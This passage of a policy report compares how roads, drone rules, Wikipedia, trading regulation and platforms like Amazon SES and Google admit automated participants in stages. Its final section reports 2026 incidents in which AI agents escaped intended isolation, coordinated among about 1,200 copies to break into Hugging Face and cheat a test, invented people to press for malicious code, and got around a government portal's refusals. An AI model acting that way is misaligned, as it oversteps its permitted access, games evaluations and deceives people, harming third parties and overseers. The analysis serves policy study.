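In 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, moved up and then back down these stages in less than three months. On 10 August the Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, after a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

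On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible response to many collisions, but here it made her injuries worse.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the company showed a video that ended when the car first stopped and did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing because it considered the cars unsafe and found that the company had misrepresented safety information.

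Cruise disputed this account. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which the company hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to play the whole video and rely on it to show what happened. Poor internet connections had probably disrupted some of the showings, and nobody had described the dragging to the regulators. The firm did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them, but it criticised the company's leadership and its hostility to regulators. Cruise later admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

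The DMV let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a driver, so formally this was a demotion to the first stage, but the practical consequences were much greater. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide, recalled the software in 950 cars, and lost its chief executive and about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The crash might have led to a short restriction and a software fix if Cruise had described it fully on the first day. This is a guess, but the order's emphasis on the missing footage supports it. A regulator that relies on a company's own data has little reason to trust the rest of the company's safety case after learning that it left out the most important fact.

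The 2026 rules turn the informal request of August 2023 into a legal power. The California DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, area, roads, hours or permitted weather, or require a person in the car, without suspending the permit. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard or a misrepresentation about safety. A regulator with these intermediate measures is more likely to act early, because it no longer has to choose between making an informal request and suspending the permit.

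### Britain authorises a company with the vehicle

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally. The safety principles behind this test must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

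Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. If the vehicle can travel with nobody ready to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. The government can issue notices, impose fines, and vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

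The Act also makes it a crime to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold information it requires. Lawmakers plausibly had cases like Cruise's omission in mind. In 2025 the government was aiming to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so it has no track record yet.

### What the crash data show

The best evidence on driverless cars in ordinary use comes from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares all of Waymo's driverless travel up to January 2025 with human driving in similar vehicles on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%) and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. None of the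 11 crash types was significantly more common among the driverless cars.

The researchers work for Waymo, although they took their crash data from reports that companies must file with the federal government. The human figures are less certain because people don't report many minor crashes to the police. A joint study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re avoids part of this problem by using insurance claims. It found two bodily injury claims against Waymo in 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. Swiss Re has its own interest in estimating risk correctly, but the study was not independent of Waymo.

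Together, these results make it likely that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the places where they operate. They do not show whether the cars also kill fewer people, because human drivers would cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles at the death rate that Kalra and Paddock cited. The results also cover only one company's system, in an operating domain that excluded most motorway travel at the time, so they are no reason to admit a competitor.

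A fleet with a low injury rate can still fail in other ways. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin. Nobody was hurt, so the injury figures would not include these incidents. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco left many of its cars stuck near traffic lights that had gone dark. California now requires quarterly reports of driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane, which would cover some of these failures.

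### Does gradual entry make better drivers?

Graduated licensing gives new human drivers access to the road in stages. A teenager first drives only with an adult in the car, and then may drive alone, but usually not late at night or with several young passengers. The restrictions end after a set period or at a certain age, often 18. New Zealand introduced such a system in 1987, and Florida became the first American state with a full one in 1996.

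The systems clearly reduce crashes among the youngest drivers. A 2011 Cochrane review by Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling found a median fall of 15.5% in the crash rate of 16-year-olds in the first year. Because that rate covers all 16-year-olds, whether or not they drive, the fall may reflect less driving, better driving, or both.

Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011), in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, looked at what happened when teenagers got older. They used official records of fatal crashes from 1986 to 2007 to compare American states with stronger programmes, which restricted both night driving and passengers, to states with none of the main elements of graduated licensing.

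| Age of driver | Change in fatal crash rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26% lower | 35% to 16% lower |
| 17 | 9% lower | 17% lower to 1% higher |
| 18 | 12% higher | 1% to 23% higher |
| 19 | 5% higher | 2% lower to 13% higher |
| 16 to 19 together | 3% lower | 8% lower to 3% higher |

Masten and colleagues estimated that the programmes were associated with about 1,350 fewer fatal crashes at age 16 and nearly 1,100 more at age 18. The increase at 18 was barely statistically significant. Over the whole age range, the data are compatible with a modest benefit or none.

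Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway (2010), in *Behavioral Impact of Graduated Driver Licensing on Teenage Driving Risk and Exposure*, tried to separate the amount of teenage driving from its quality with a statistical model of fatal crashes. They found that graduated licensing reduced crashes by limiting how much teenagers drove, mainly at night. They also found that teenagers drove no better while the rules applied to them or afterwards.

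This does not show that the stages made anyone a worse driver. In most states the rules stop at 18, so a teenager who dislikes them can wait and get a full licence with no supervised stage. The group of 18-year-old drivers then contains more complete beginners. New Jersey applies its restrictions to new drivers up to the age of 21, and a 2010 evaluation there by Williams and colleagues found lower crash rates at both 17 and 18. This is evidence from only one state, but it fits the idea that exempting new drivers at 18 causes some of the harm.

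I think exposure explains most of the benefit, and that the exemption explains at least part of the rise at 18. 

Reducing 16-year-olds' exposure to risk is worthwhile if it prevents fatal crashes, even if it does not make them better drivers. A marketplace that starts agents on small orders also benefits from reduced exposure, but it should expect even less improvement from practice. An agent whose model stays fixed does not get better at buying gloves with practice, although its provider can use the record of its purchases to improve the next version.

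An agent that signs in to the marketplace with the office manager's password skips every stage, much like a teenager who waits until 18. If the marketplace makes its stages slow and still lets agents sign in this way, it will push the most impatient users towards the route with the fewest limits.

### Who answers when nobody is driving?

As vehicles take over more of the driving, the law moves responsibility away from the person inside. Engineers grade cars by how much they rely on that person. At level 3, the car drives itself, but someone must be ready to take over when alerted. At level 4, it needs no human backup while it stays within its operating domain, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere.

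Britain's Act follows this division. The person in the driver's seat, the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car signals them to take over and gives them enough time, they become responsible for the driving again. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured cyclist does not have to prove a software defect.

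The proposed American drone rule would move responsibility from the individual pilot to the organisation that runs the flights, according to National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights*. California has made a similar change to traffic enforcement. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to the manufacturer. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as dangerous.

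Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief published with the Ada Lovelace Institute, applies the British approach to AI agents and proposes five levels of autonomy. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user bears most of the liability. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility begins to move to the developers and the companies that build the agent into their products. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with little human involvement, and the developers and providers bear more of the liability because the user has little control.

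The argument depends on who could have prevented the harm. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to show that a particular party failed to take reasonable care. With an agent, one company may have trained the model, another may have written the software around it, and the user may have given it a vague instruction. Interface suggests that levels of autonomy would help courts decide how much care to expect from each party. It also recommends mandatory logs of agents' decisions and insurance that pays victims first, as in Britain.

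For the dental practice, this would put most of the blame for a bad order on the office manager while she places every order herself, and more of it on the provider once the agent buys alone. The two-hour cancellation window, like a car's request that the driver take over, could return responsibility to her only if she had a realistic chance to see the notice and act on it.

The analogy has some gaps. A British car gets its legal status from government authorisation, but no comparable body decides that an agent has reached level 5. A provider could therefore add an "approve" button mainly to keep the liability with its customers. A passenger in a driverless car controls little beyond the destination, whereas the manager chooses the agent's budget, sellers and credentials. The brief groups the parties into developers and users, leaving out the marketplace, whose checkout software may be the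 last thing that could have stopped the order.

The insurance proposal seems more useful than the levels. A seller with forty boxes of returned gloves mainly wants to be paid quickly, and an insurer is better placed than the seller to argue with a provider about whose software failed.

### The tools these regimes share

Each of these regimes limits where the vehicle may operate, designates someone responsible for it, requires reports and allows the authorities to withdraw access.

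| Regime | Operating domain | Responsible party | Reports | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European drones, specific category | The flights in the authorisation | The operator | Serious incidents | The authority limits, suspends or revokes the authorisation |
| Small American drones | Within sight and below 400 feet, unless the FAA grants a waiver | The pilot | Serious injuries and significant damage | The FAA suspends or revokes the pilot's certificate or the waiver |
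| California's deployed cars | Approved areas, roads, speeds, weather and hours | The manufacturer | Crashes; quarterly mileage and failures | The DMV restricts, suspends or revokes the permit |
| British self-driving vehicles | The places and conditions in the authorisation | The self-driving entity, with a licensed operator if nobody is ready to take over | Safety information that the regulator requires | The government varies, suspends or withdraws the authorisation |
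| Teenage drivers | Limited hours and passengers | The driver | Police records of crashes and offences | The state extends a stage or suspends the licence |

The tools depend on one another. A regulator can't enforce an operating domain if it doesn't know when cars leave that domain, and it can't suspend anyone if it doesn't know who is responsible. Reporting is probably the weakest of the four, because the party with the most to lose from a report usually holds the facts. SFMTA notes that California's earlier rules required reports of crashes and of each time a car left autonomous mode under test permits, but required neither under deployment permits, which gave cars more freedom. The 2026 rules require reports at both stages and add sources outside the company, including police notices and complaints from the public. A marketplace has an advantage in reporting because it records every order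 itself and hears directly from sellers.

Withdrawing permission also has to be safe and open to challenge. A car that loses its permission on a busy road still has to get out of traffic, so California requires companies to explain how their cars come to a controlled stop. A company that faces an immediate suspension can ask for a hearing within five days, and the California DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The suspension stays in force in the meantime so that other road users do not bear the risk during the dispute.

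## Which digital systems already admit automated participants in stages?

Wikipedia, stock exchanges and some commercial platforms have let outside software act in their systems for years. Their rules contain most parts of a staged scheme, including trials, caps, approval and withdrawal. Evidence that the rules prevent harm is harder to find, because few hosts have measured whether they do.

### How Wikipedia approves a bot

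On the English-language Wikipedia, a bot is a program that changes pages without a person deciding on each edit. Bots can edit much faster than people, and each edit gets less scrutiny. Wikipedia's bot policy as of May 2024 therefore required approval for every task a bot performed.

The operator creates a separate account whose name marks it as automated, usually by ending in "Bot". The application describes the task, how fast and how often the bot will run, and where other editors have agreed that the task is worth doing. The operator must also be an editor in good standing with experience in that kind of work. Volunteers close some applications early because the applicant knows too little about how the site works, according to Wikipedia's *Not ready to be a bot operator*.

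The Bot Approvals Group, a panel of volunteers with programming experience, then usually allows a short trial, often about 50 edits. The bot has to run slowly enough for people to check its work. The operator reviews the edits and repairs any damage, and other editors can comment. The group can extend the trial, approve the task or decline it. It can also skip the trial for simple, uncontroversial tasks, especially if it already trusts the operator.

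An approved bot receives the "bot flag", a marker on its account that relaxes some of the software's limits. The flag also hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes, so fewer people see its work after approval. That is a good reason to hold the trial first, but the trial is a weak test because fifty clean edits cannot rule out an error rate of 5%. At the normal maximum of 20 edits a minute, a bot with that error rate would make 60 bad edits an hour. Wikipedia can accept this risk because its editors can easily undo most edits.

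Approval covers only the task in the application. An operator whose bot archives one group's discussions can change how old a discussion must be before it is archived, but should apply again before archiving another group's page. The policy also bars unsupervised bots from making most changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections. It makes exceptions if the operator can show that the bot will make no false corrections, or if the community accepts a certain error rate.

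ClueBot NG, which uses machine learning to find and undo vandalism, works under the second exception. Its operators have reported that, at one setting, it wrongly undoes about 1 in 1,000 good edits and catches roughly 40% of vandalism. The community can judge that trade-off because both rates are measurable. A marketplace would need similar figures for each kind of decision it lets a purchasing agent make alone.

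Some Wikipedia bots can delete pages or block users, which otherwise only administrators can do. The operator of such a bot must already be an administrator, and the bot normally loses these powers as soon as its operator does. The dental practice's agent could follow the same rule, so that it never holds a permission the office manager lacks.

### Withdrawing a bot's approval

Any administrator can block a bot that runs without approval or goes beyond its approved task. Many bots also have a stop button that other editors can use. If a bot works as designed but has lost the community's support, editors can revoke its approval, remove its flag or add conditions through a slower process of public discussion. Approval lapses if both the bot and its operator have been inactive for two years.

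The approvers have also needed supervision. In 2007 an editor proposed abolishing the group, calling it a self-perpetuating bureaucracy. Wikipedia then tried letting anyone with suitable experience join. The Signpost's *BAG, CU nominations* (2008) reports that the trial ended after a self-nominated member hastily approved a bot that did not follow the rules. Candidates must now go through a week of public discussion before joining.

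Wikipedia has approved more than 2,000 bot tasks, and around 300 accounts hold the bot flag. A refusal rate would be hard to interpret because operators withdraw some applications and abandon others.

Research on these bots covers their work more than the approval process. Geiger and Halfaker, in *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), studied four periods in 2011 when ClueBot NG was offline. Editors and other tools eventually removed the damaging edits, but took almost twice as long to do so. This is good evidence that one approved bot was useful, but it does not show how many harmful bots the approval process kept out.

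Approving bots individually can also miss problems between them. Tsvetkova and colleagues (*Even Good Bots Fight*, 2017) found that bots on the English Wikipedia undid one another's edits an average of 105 times each over ten years, compared with 3 times for human editors, and interpreted many of these reversals as conflict. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) examined the cases more closely and found that most were routine maintenance, such as two bots updating the same link as pages moved. Geiger and Halfaker's interpretation is more convincing because it considers what the edits did as well as how many there were. A marketplace that counted only cancelled orders could also mistake routine activity for conflict.

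### AI agents that did not apply

In March 2026 the English Wikipedia banned using AI models "to generate or rewrite" articles, according to Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to 'generate or rewrite' articles* (2026). Editors can still use the models for translation and copy-editing. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* explains that the earlier rule had banned only using them to create new articles from scratch. When copy-editing their own writing, editors may accept a model's suggested refinements after checking them, provided the model adds no content.

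The rule bars AI agents from writing articles, their most obvious use on an encyclopedia. It does not seem to bar an agent from a narrow maintenance task, such as archiving discussions, if the approvals group agrees. But the ban on context-sensitive changes would still exclude much of the work that an agent does better than a simple script. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in June that the site did not trust AI enough to give it a direct role in editing (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

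The best-known case began before the new rule, when an account called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles in early March. Volunteers recognised the style as AI-generated, and the account then admitted that it was an agent, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. Gizmodo reports that Wikipedia blocked it for running unapproved bot scripts, and the agent acknowledged on its blog that it had not applied for approval.

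One editor had also tried to stop the agent with a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in the underlying model. This worked once, but by the second attempt the operator had changed the code, and the agent responded by complaining about the editor's conduct. The block still held because Wikipedia's software enforced it. Administrators later removed the agent's last permission, the ability to edit its own discussion page.

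Editors reported another suspected agent on 19 March. It ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, which make automated traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. The Wikipedian notes that an agent can edit at a human pace, so rules that flag unusual speed may miss it.

In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, said it had found unauthorised edits that it believed came from OpenAI's agents. According to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026), almost all were in "sandbox" areas for test edits, but a few were attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems. Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026) reports that OpenAI said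 it was working with the foundation to analyse the activity.

The agents probably caused more trouble by reading than by editing. They made millions of requests and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a data service, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Wikipedia requires approval for bots whose actions appear in its logs, such as edits and uploads, but reading does not appear in those logs. Its bot policy does prohibit downloading large parts of the site page by page. The cap on page requests at the purchasing agent's browsing stage guards against the same kind of overload.

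None of these agents is reported to have applied for approval. Libera.Chat, a network of online chat rooms, requires permission from a room's operators before a bot joins. According to its *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026), people kept deploying AI agents anyway, and several sent emails suggesting they thought their software was exempt. The network's policy assumes that a language model may take any action its surrounding software allows.

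### How Europe tests trading algorithms

A trading algorithm sets the timing, price and quantity of orders with little or no human involvement. In the European Union, investment firms that use such algorithms must follow Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018.

The firm must first test the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading and show that it behaves as intended, follows the trading venue's rules and does not contribute to disorderly markets. A *conformance test* then checks whether the firm's system works properly with the venue's, for example by processing its data correctly. This test does little to assess whether the trading strategy is wise. A person designated by senior management must authorise the launch and any substantial update.

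Before the launch, the firm also sets limits on four things:

- the number of financial instruments that the algorithm trades
- the price, value and number of its orders
- the positions it can build up
- the number of venues to which it sends orders

These required initial limits resemble the caps in an agent's first stage. However, RTS 6 sets no minimum amount of successful trading before a firm can raise them, so the firm decides when to do so.

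Other controls apply after launch. The firm's software must block orders that are too large or too far from the market price, and limit the number of messages sent to a venue. If a strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated employee turns it back on. Staff monitor trading in real time and receive alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Each year the firm reviews its systems and tests whether they can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

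The firm also needs a *kill function*, which can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all venues. To use it selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. The kill function does not reverse completed trades, just as revoking the purchasing agent's permissions does not undo an order for gloves that the seller has already posted.

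An error at Citigroup in London shows these controls both working and failing. On 2 May 2022 a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion, according to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Automatic limits blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The trader could dismiss a pop-up of hundreds of warnings without reading them all. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total. The automatic limits reduced the damage, but the warnings did not stop the trader, just as a busy office manager can approve requests without reading them properly.

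### America makes the broker responsible

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. The rule stopped some brokers from letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking the orders first. It also applies to brokers' own trading.

A broker must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. It must also reject apparent errors, such as orders of an unreasonable size or price and orders that look like duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks directly, so a customer cannot switch them off. The broker reviews the controls every year, and its chief executive certifies that they comply with the rule.

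The rule covers orders rather than strategies, so the broker does not have to understand why a customer wants to trade. Similarly, a marketplace can cap spending by a stranger's agent without understanding the reason for each purchase.

The American rule has no trial stage. New and existing customers face the same kinds of checks, although the broker can give them different limits. The rule is still a useful precedent for staged admission because the limits operate outside the trading software.

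### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012, when the Market Access Rule was already in force. The SEC's October 2013 order describes what went wrong.

Knight updated its order-routing software to take part in an upcoming New York Stock Exchange programme for orders from small investors. The new code reused a flag, or software switch, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using this function in 2003 but had left its code on the servers. In 2005 the company moved the part of the software that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and it did not retest the function.

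Knight installed the new code over several days, starting on 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. The company had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. A stage produces useful evidence only if the system does real work during it. Knight's gradual rollout provided almost no evidence about how the code would perform, because the exchange's programme had not begun and no orders for it were arriving.

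On the morning of 1 August, before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing an error message that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough.

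In about 45 minutes, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute, and ended up owning about $3.5 billion of stocks it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning.

Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so incoming orders activated Power Peg on those servers as well. Knight had no adequate written procedures for such an emergency, and its technicians were diagnosing the fault while trading continued.

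Knight's trading also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Exchanges cancelled trades in only a few stocks, and Knight bore the loss on most of its positions. Investors rescued the company with $400 million, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

A second technician might have noticed the missing code, but the most important missing control was an automatic stop when orders or positions exceeded a limit. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected the limit to software that could stop new orders. The positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. A check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could also have stopped the server, even if nobody knew what Power Peg was.

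The SEC fined Knight $12 million for violating the Market Access Rule, in the first enforcement case under that rule. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after mistakenly using test data in live trading, and the SEC criticised it for responding too narrowly. The rule had not ensured that Knight's controls worked. A marketplace should therefore test its own limits by sending orders that those limits should reject.

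### Strategies that change after the test

RTS 6 requires new tests before a firm deploys an algorithm or substantially updates it. This works best for algorithms whose strategies change only when someone at the firm releases new code. In a survey of research, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026) distinguish such algorithms from agents that adapt their strategies as markets change. They warn that this adaptation complicates traditional validation and risk assessment.

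One design in the survey shows how a trading system can change after it has been tested. One component assesses factual information, such as prices and news, another assesses opinions and market mood, and a third combines the two assessments into a trading decision. A "reflection agent" then reviews the results and adjusts how much weight each assessment receives in future trades. A firm might test a cautious strategy in January and be running one driven mostly by market mood in June, without anyone having released an update.

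As with a provider's updates to a purchasing agent, the firm can neither start again after every change nor ignore them all. It might compromise by testing the agent across a fixed range of weights and having separate software keep the weights within that range. This would work less well for an agent that can invent new kinds of strategy.

Fixed limits on price, value and message rates remain useful when a strategy changes. They are less useful against many agents that respond to the same event in the same way. Aldridge and colleagues describe a common training goal in which the reward at time *t* is

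R_t = r_t / σ_t,

where r_t is the return and σ_t is the volatility, or how much prices vary. An agent with this goal learns to reduce its holdings when volatility rises. If many firms trained agents this way, the agents could all sell during the same shock and push prices down further, even if every firm stayed within its limits. The survey warns about such correlated behaviour. The argument is plausible, but it does not show how often this will happen.

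### A quota that grows with the sender's record

Companies use Amazon's Simple Email Service (SES) to send receipts, newsletters and other bulk messages. Spam from one customer can make email providers less willing to accept other customers' messages, so Amazon has a reason to admit new senders gradually.

A new Amazon Simple Email Service account starts in a "sandbox". It can send up to 200 messages a day, at most one per second, and only to addresses the customer has verified or to Amazon's test addresses. To leave the sandbox, the customer describes what it will send and how it handles recipients who unsubscribe or complain. Amazon usually responds within a day. An approved account often starts with a quota of 50,000 messages a day, which can increase if the customer sends mail that recipients want and uses most of the quota.

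The customer cannot write to strangers from the sandbox, so the sandbox tests whether the customer's software works but not whether strangers want the messages. The first promotion therefore depends mostly on what the customer promises. Evidence of the customer's conduct comes later, when messages bounce because the address does not exist or recipients mark them as spam.

Amazon may review an account when its bounce rate reaches 5% or its complaint rate reaches 0.1%, and may stop the account from sending mail at 10% or 0.5%. These limits give recipients some say in whether an account can keep sending. A marketplace could give sellers a similar role by counting returns and justified complaints, although it would have to guard against sellers who complain to get rid of an agent that bargains hard.

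Applicants can easily lie about what they plan to do. In September 2025 the security company Wiz described an attack in which thieves used a stolen Amazon key to request production access in many regions within seconds. Amazon accepted a generic explanation and raised their limit from 200 messages a day to 50,000, which they used for phishing, or tricking people into revealing passwords. That is a large increase to grant based on the applicant's own description. Smaller increases would have given complaints more time to arrive before the thieves could reach so many people.

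### Google reviews apps that want private data

Google lets outside apps request access to a user's account through OAuth, the delegation system that South and colleagues would extend to agents. Google sorts the permissions by risk. An app that asks only for basic profile information needs relatively little review. Access to a user's calendar is classed as "sensitive", and reading the user's email is classed as "restricted".

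An unverified app that requests sensitive or restricted data shows users a warning and can normally reach only 100 new users over its lifetime. To remove this cap, the developer must explain why the app needs each permission and submit a video showing how it uses the data. If the app handles restricted data on its own servers, an approved laboratory usually has to assess its security, and the developer must repeat the process at least once a year. A request for additional sensitive permissions requires another review.

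Google limits an app's number of users separately from its permissions, so a developer cannot expose many people to the app before anyone has reviewed it.

A phishing attack in May 2017 showed why review was necessary. A malicious app named "Google Docs" requested access to people's email and contacts, then used it to send itself to more people. Google said it stopped the campaign within about an hour, after it had affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users, or up to roughly a million people. Over the following months, the company tightened its review of new apps and added the warning for unverified ones. Google's response shows that a central host can quickly disable an app for everyone. It is not evidence that the later review prevents similar attacks, and there seems to be no public comparison of misuse before and after the change.

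The cost of review is easier to document. When Google announced the security assessments in 2018, it estimated they would cost developers $15,000 to $75,000 or more. IFTTT, a service that connects apps, removed most of its Gmail features in 2019 and attributed this to the new requirements. Google later introduced cheaper assessments for simpler apps.

### Who judges, and who notices?

| System | Who judges | Main evidence | Fastest withdrawal | Cost of review |
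|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia bots | A volunteer panel, after public comment | Trial edits and the operator's record | An administrator blocks the account | Volunteers' time; the operator may wait for weeks |
| European trading algorithms | The firm that uses them; the venue checks the connection | The firm's own tests | The firm cancels its open orders | The firm pays for tests, monitoring and yearly reviews |
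| American market access | The broker | Whether each order is within preset limits | The broker's software rejects new orders | The broker pays for controls and yearly reviews |
| Amazon's email service | Amazon | The customer's description, then bounces and complaints | Amazon stops the account from sending | No application fee; usually about a day |
| Google's app review | Google, with a laboratory for some restricted data | The stated need for each permission and security tests | Google disables the app for all users | Staff time and, for some restricted data, laboratory fees |

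Trading firms have a strong financial reason to judge their own software carefully, because they lose money when it fails, but Knight's loss shows that this incentive is not enough. The provider of a purchasing agent has a weaker incentive, since the practice and the sellers bear most of the cost of a bad order. A marketplace that relied on the provider's tests would therefore need stronger outside checks than a stock exchange does.

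All five systems can withdraw access quickly once someone decides to, but noticing the problem and finding its source can take much longer. Knight needed about 45 minutes to stop its own software, and the Wikimedia Foundation publicly linked OpenAI's agents to the May outage only in October. Signed requests could shorten the search for the source, but only for agents whose operators agree to sign. Automatic limits help before anyone has identified the cause, and the Citigroup case is the clearest evidence here that such a control reduced harm. The evidence for approval procedures is much weaker, because a host rarely learns what a rejected applicant would have done.

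Agents could also make review more work, because an agent can write a plausible application in seconds that a volunteer may need an hour to check. A host that reviews applications free of charge might soon receive more than it can read. Wikipedia's requirement that operators first build a record as editors limits this problem, because that record takes time to earn. Amazon's written description limits it much less. A marketplace could let software admit agents to a low-stakes stage and reserve human review for those that complete it.

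## Where do the differences between physical and digital systems matter?

Regulators of roads and airspace rely partly on physical facts. A car can be in only one place at a time, a factory has to build the next one, and a crash leaves wreckage and witnesses. None of this is true of an AI agent, so a host that borrows a tool from these regulators has to check whether the tool depends on such facts. Software also gives the host powers that no road authority has, such as setting a spending limit exact to the cent. In 2026, agents from several laboratories entered systems that nobody had meant them to enter, and the reports on these incidents show which tools work.

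### Four incidents and the limits people assumed

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It intended the agents to stay off the internet and work separately, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but they got online, shared what they found and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached internal datasets and several credentials, but found no sign of tampering with public models. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later finding that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the kind of test the agents were taking. The agents were looking for a way to pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying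 to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

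OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the live systems of three organisations. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the models took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data.

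The remaining case began with a research task, not a hacking exercise. In June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal refused some of its requests. The agent got around the restrictions and reached non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

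| Incident | Limit that people assumed | What the agents reached | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | The agents had no internet access and could not contact one another | Internal systems, credentials and five customer datasets | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week later |
| AISI's exercise, July | Agents with open internet access would stay within the exercise | Real people and a public code platform; the most serious attempts failed | AISI's security team, from unusual network traffic |
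| Anthropic's tests, from April | The agents had no internet access | Live systems of three organisations | Anthropic, in a later search of its records |
| Medicare statistics portal, June | The portal's refusals would stop the agent | Non-public files | OpenAI, in a review in August |

### Copies and the faults they share

The proposed American cap of 100 delivery drones works because somebody has to buy, store and maintain each drone. A purchasing agent can simply be copied, so if a marketplace limits each agent to 300 page requests an hour, 1,200 copies can still make 360,000 requests an hour.

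Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was one of three outside investigators to whom OpenAI gave access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board in July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had posted, and they had found a general way to cheat on the test. One agent handed its work to another that had the same task and a larger budget.

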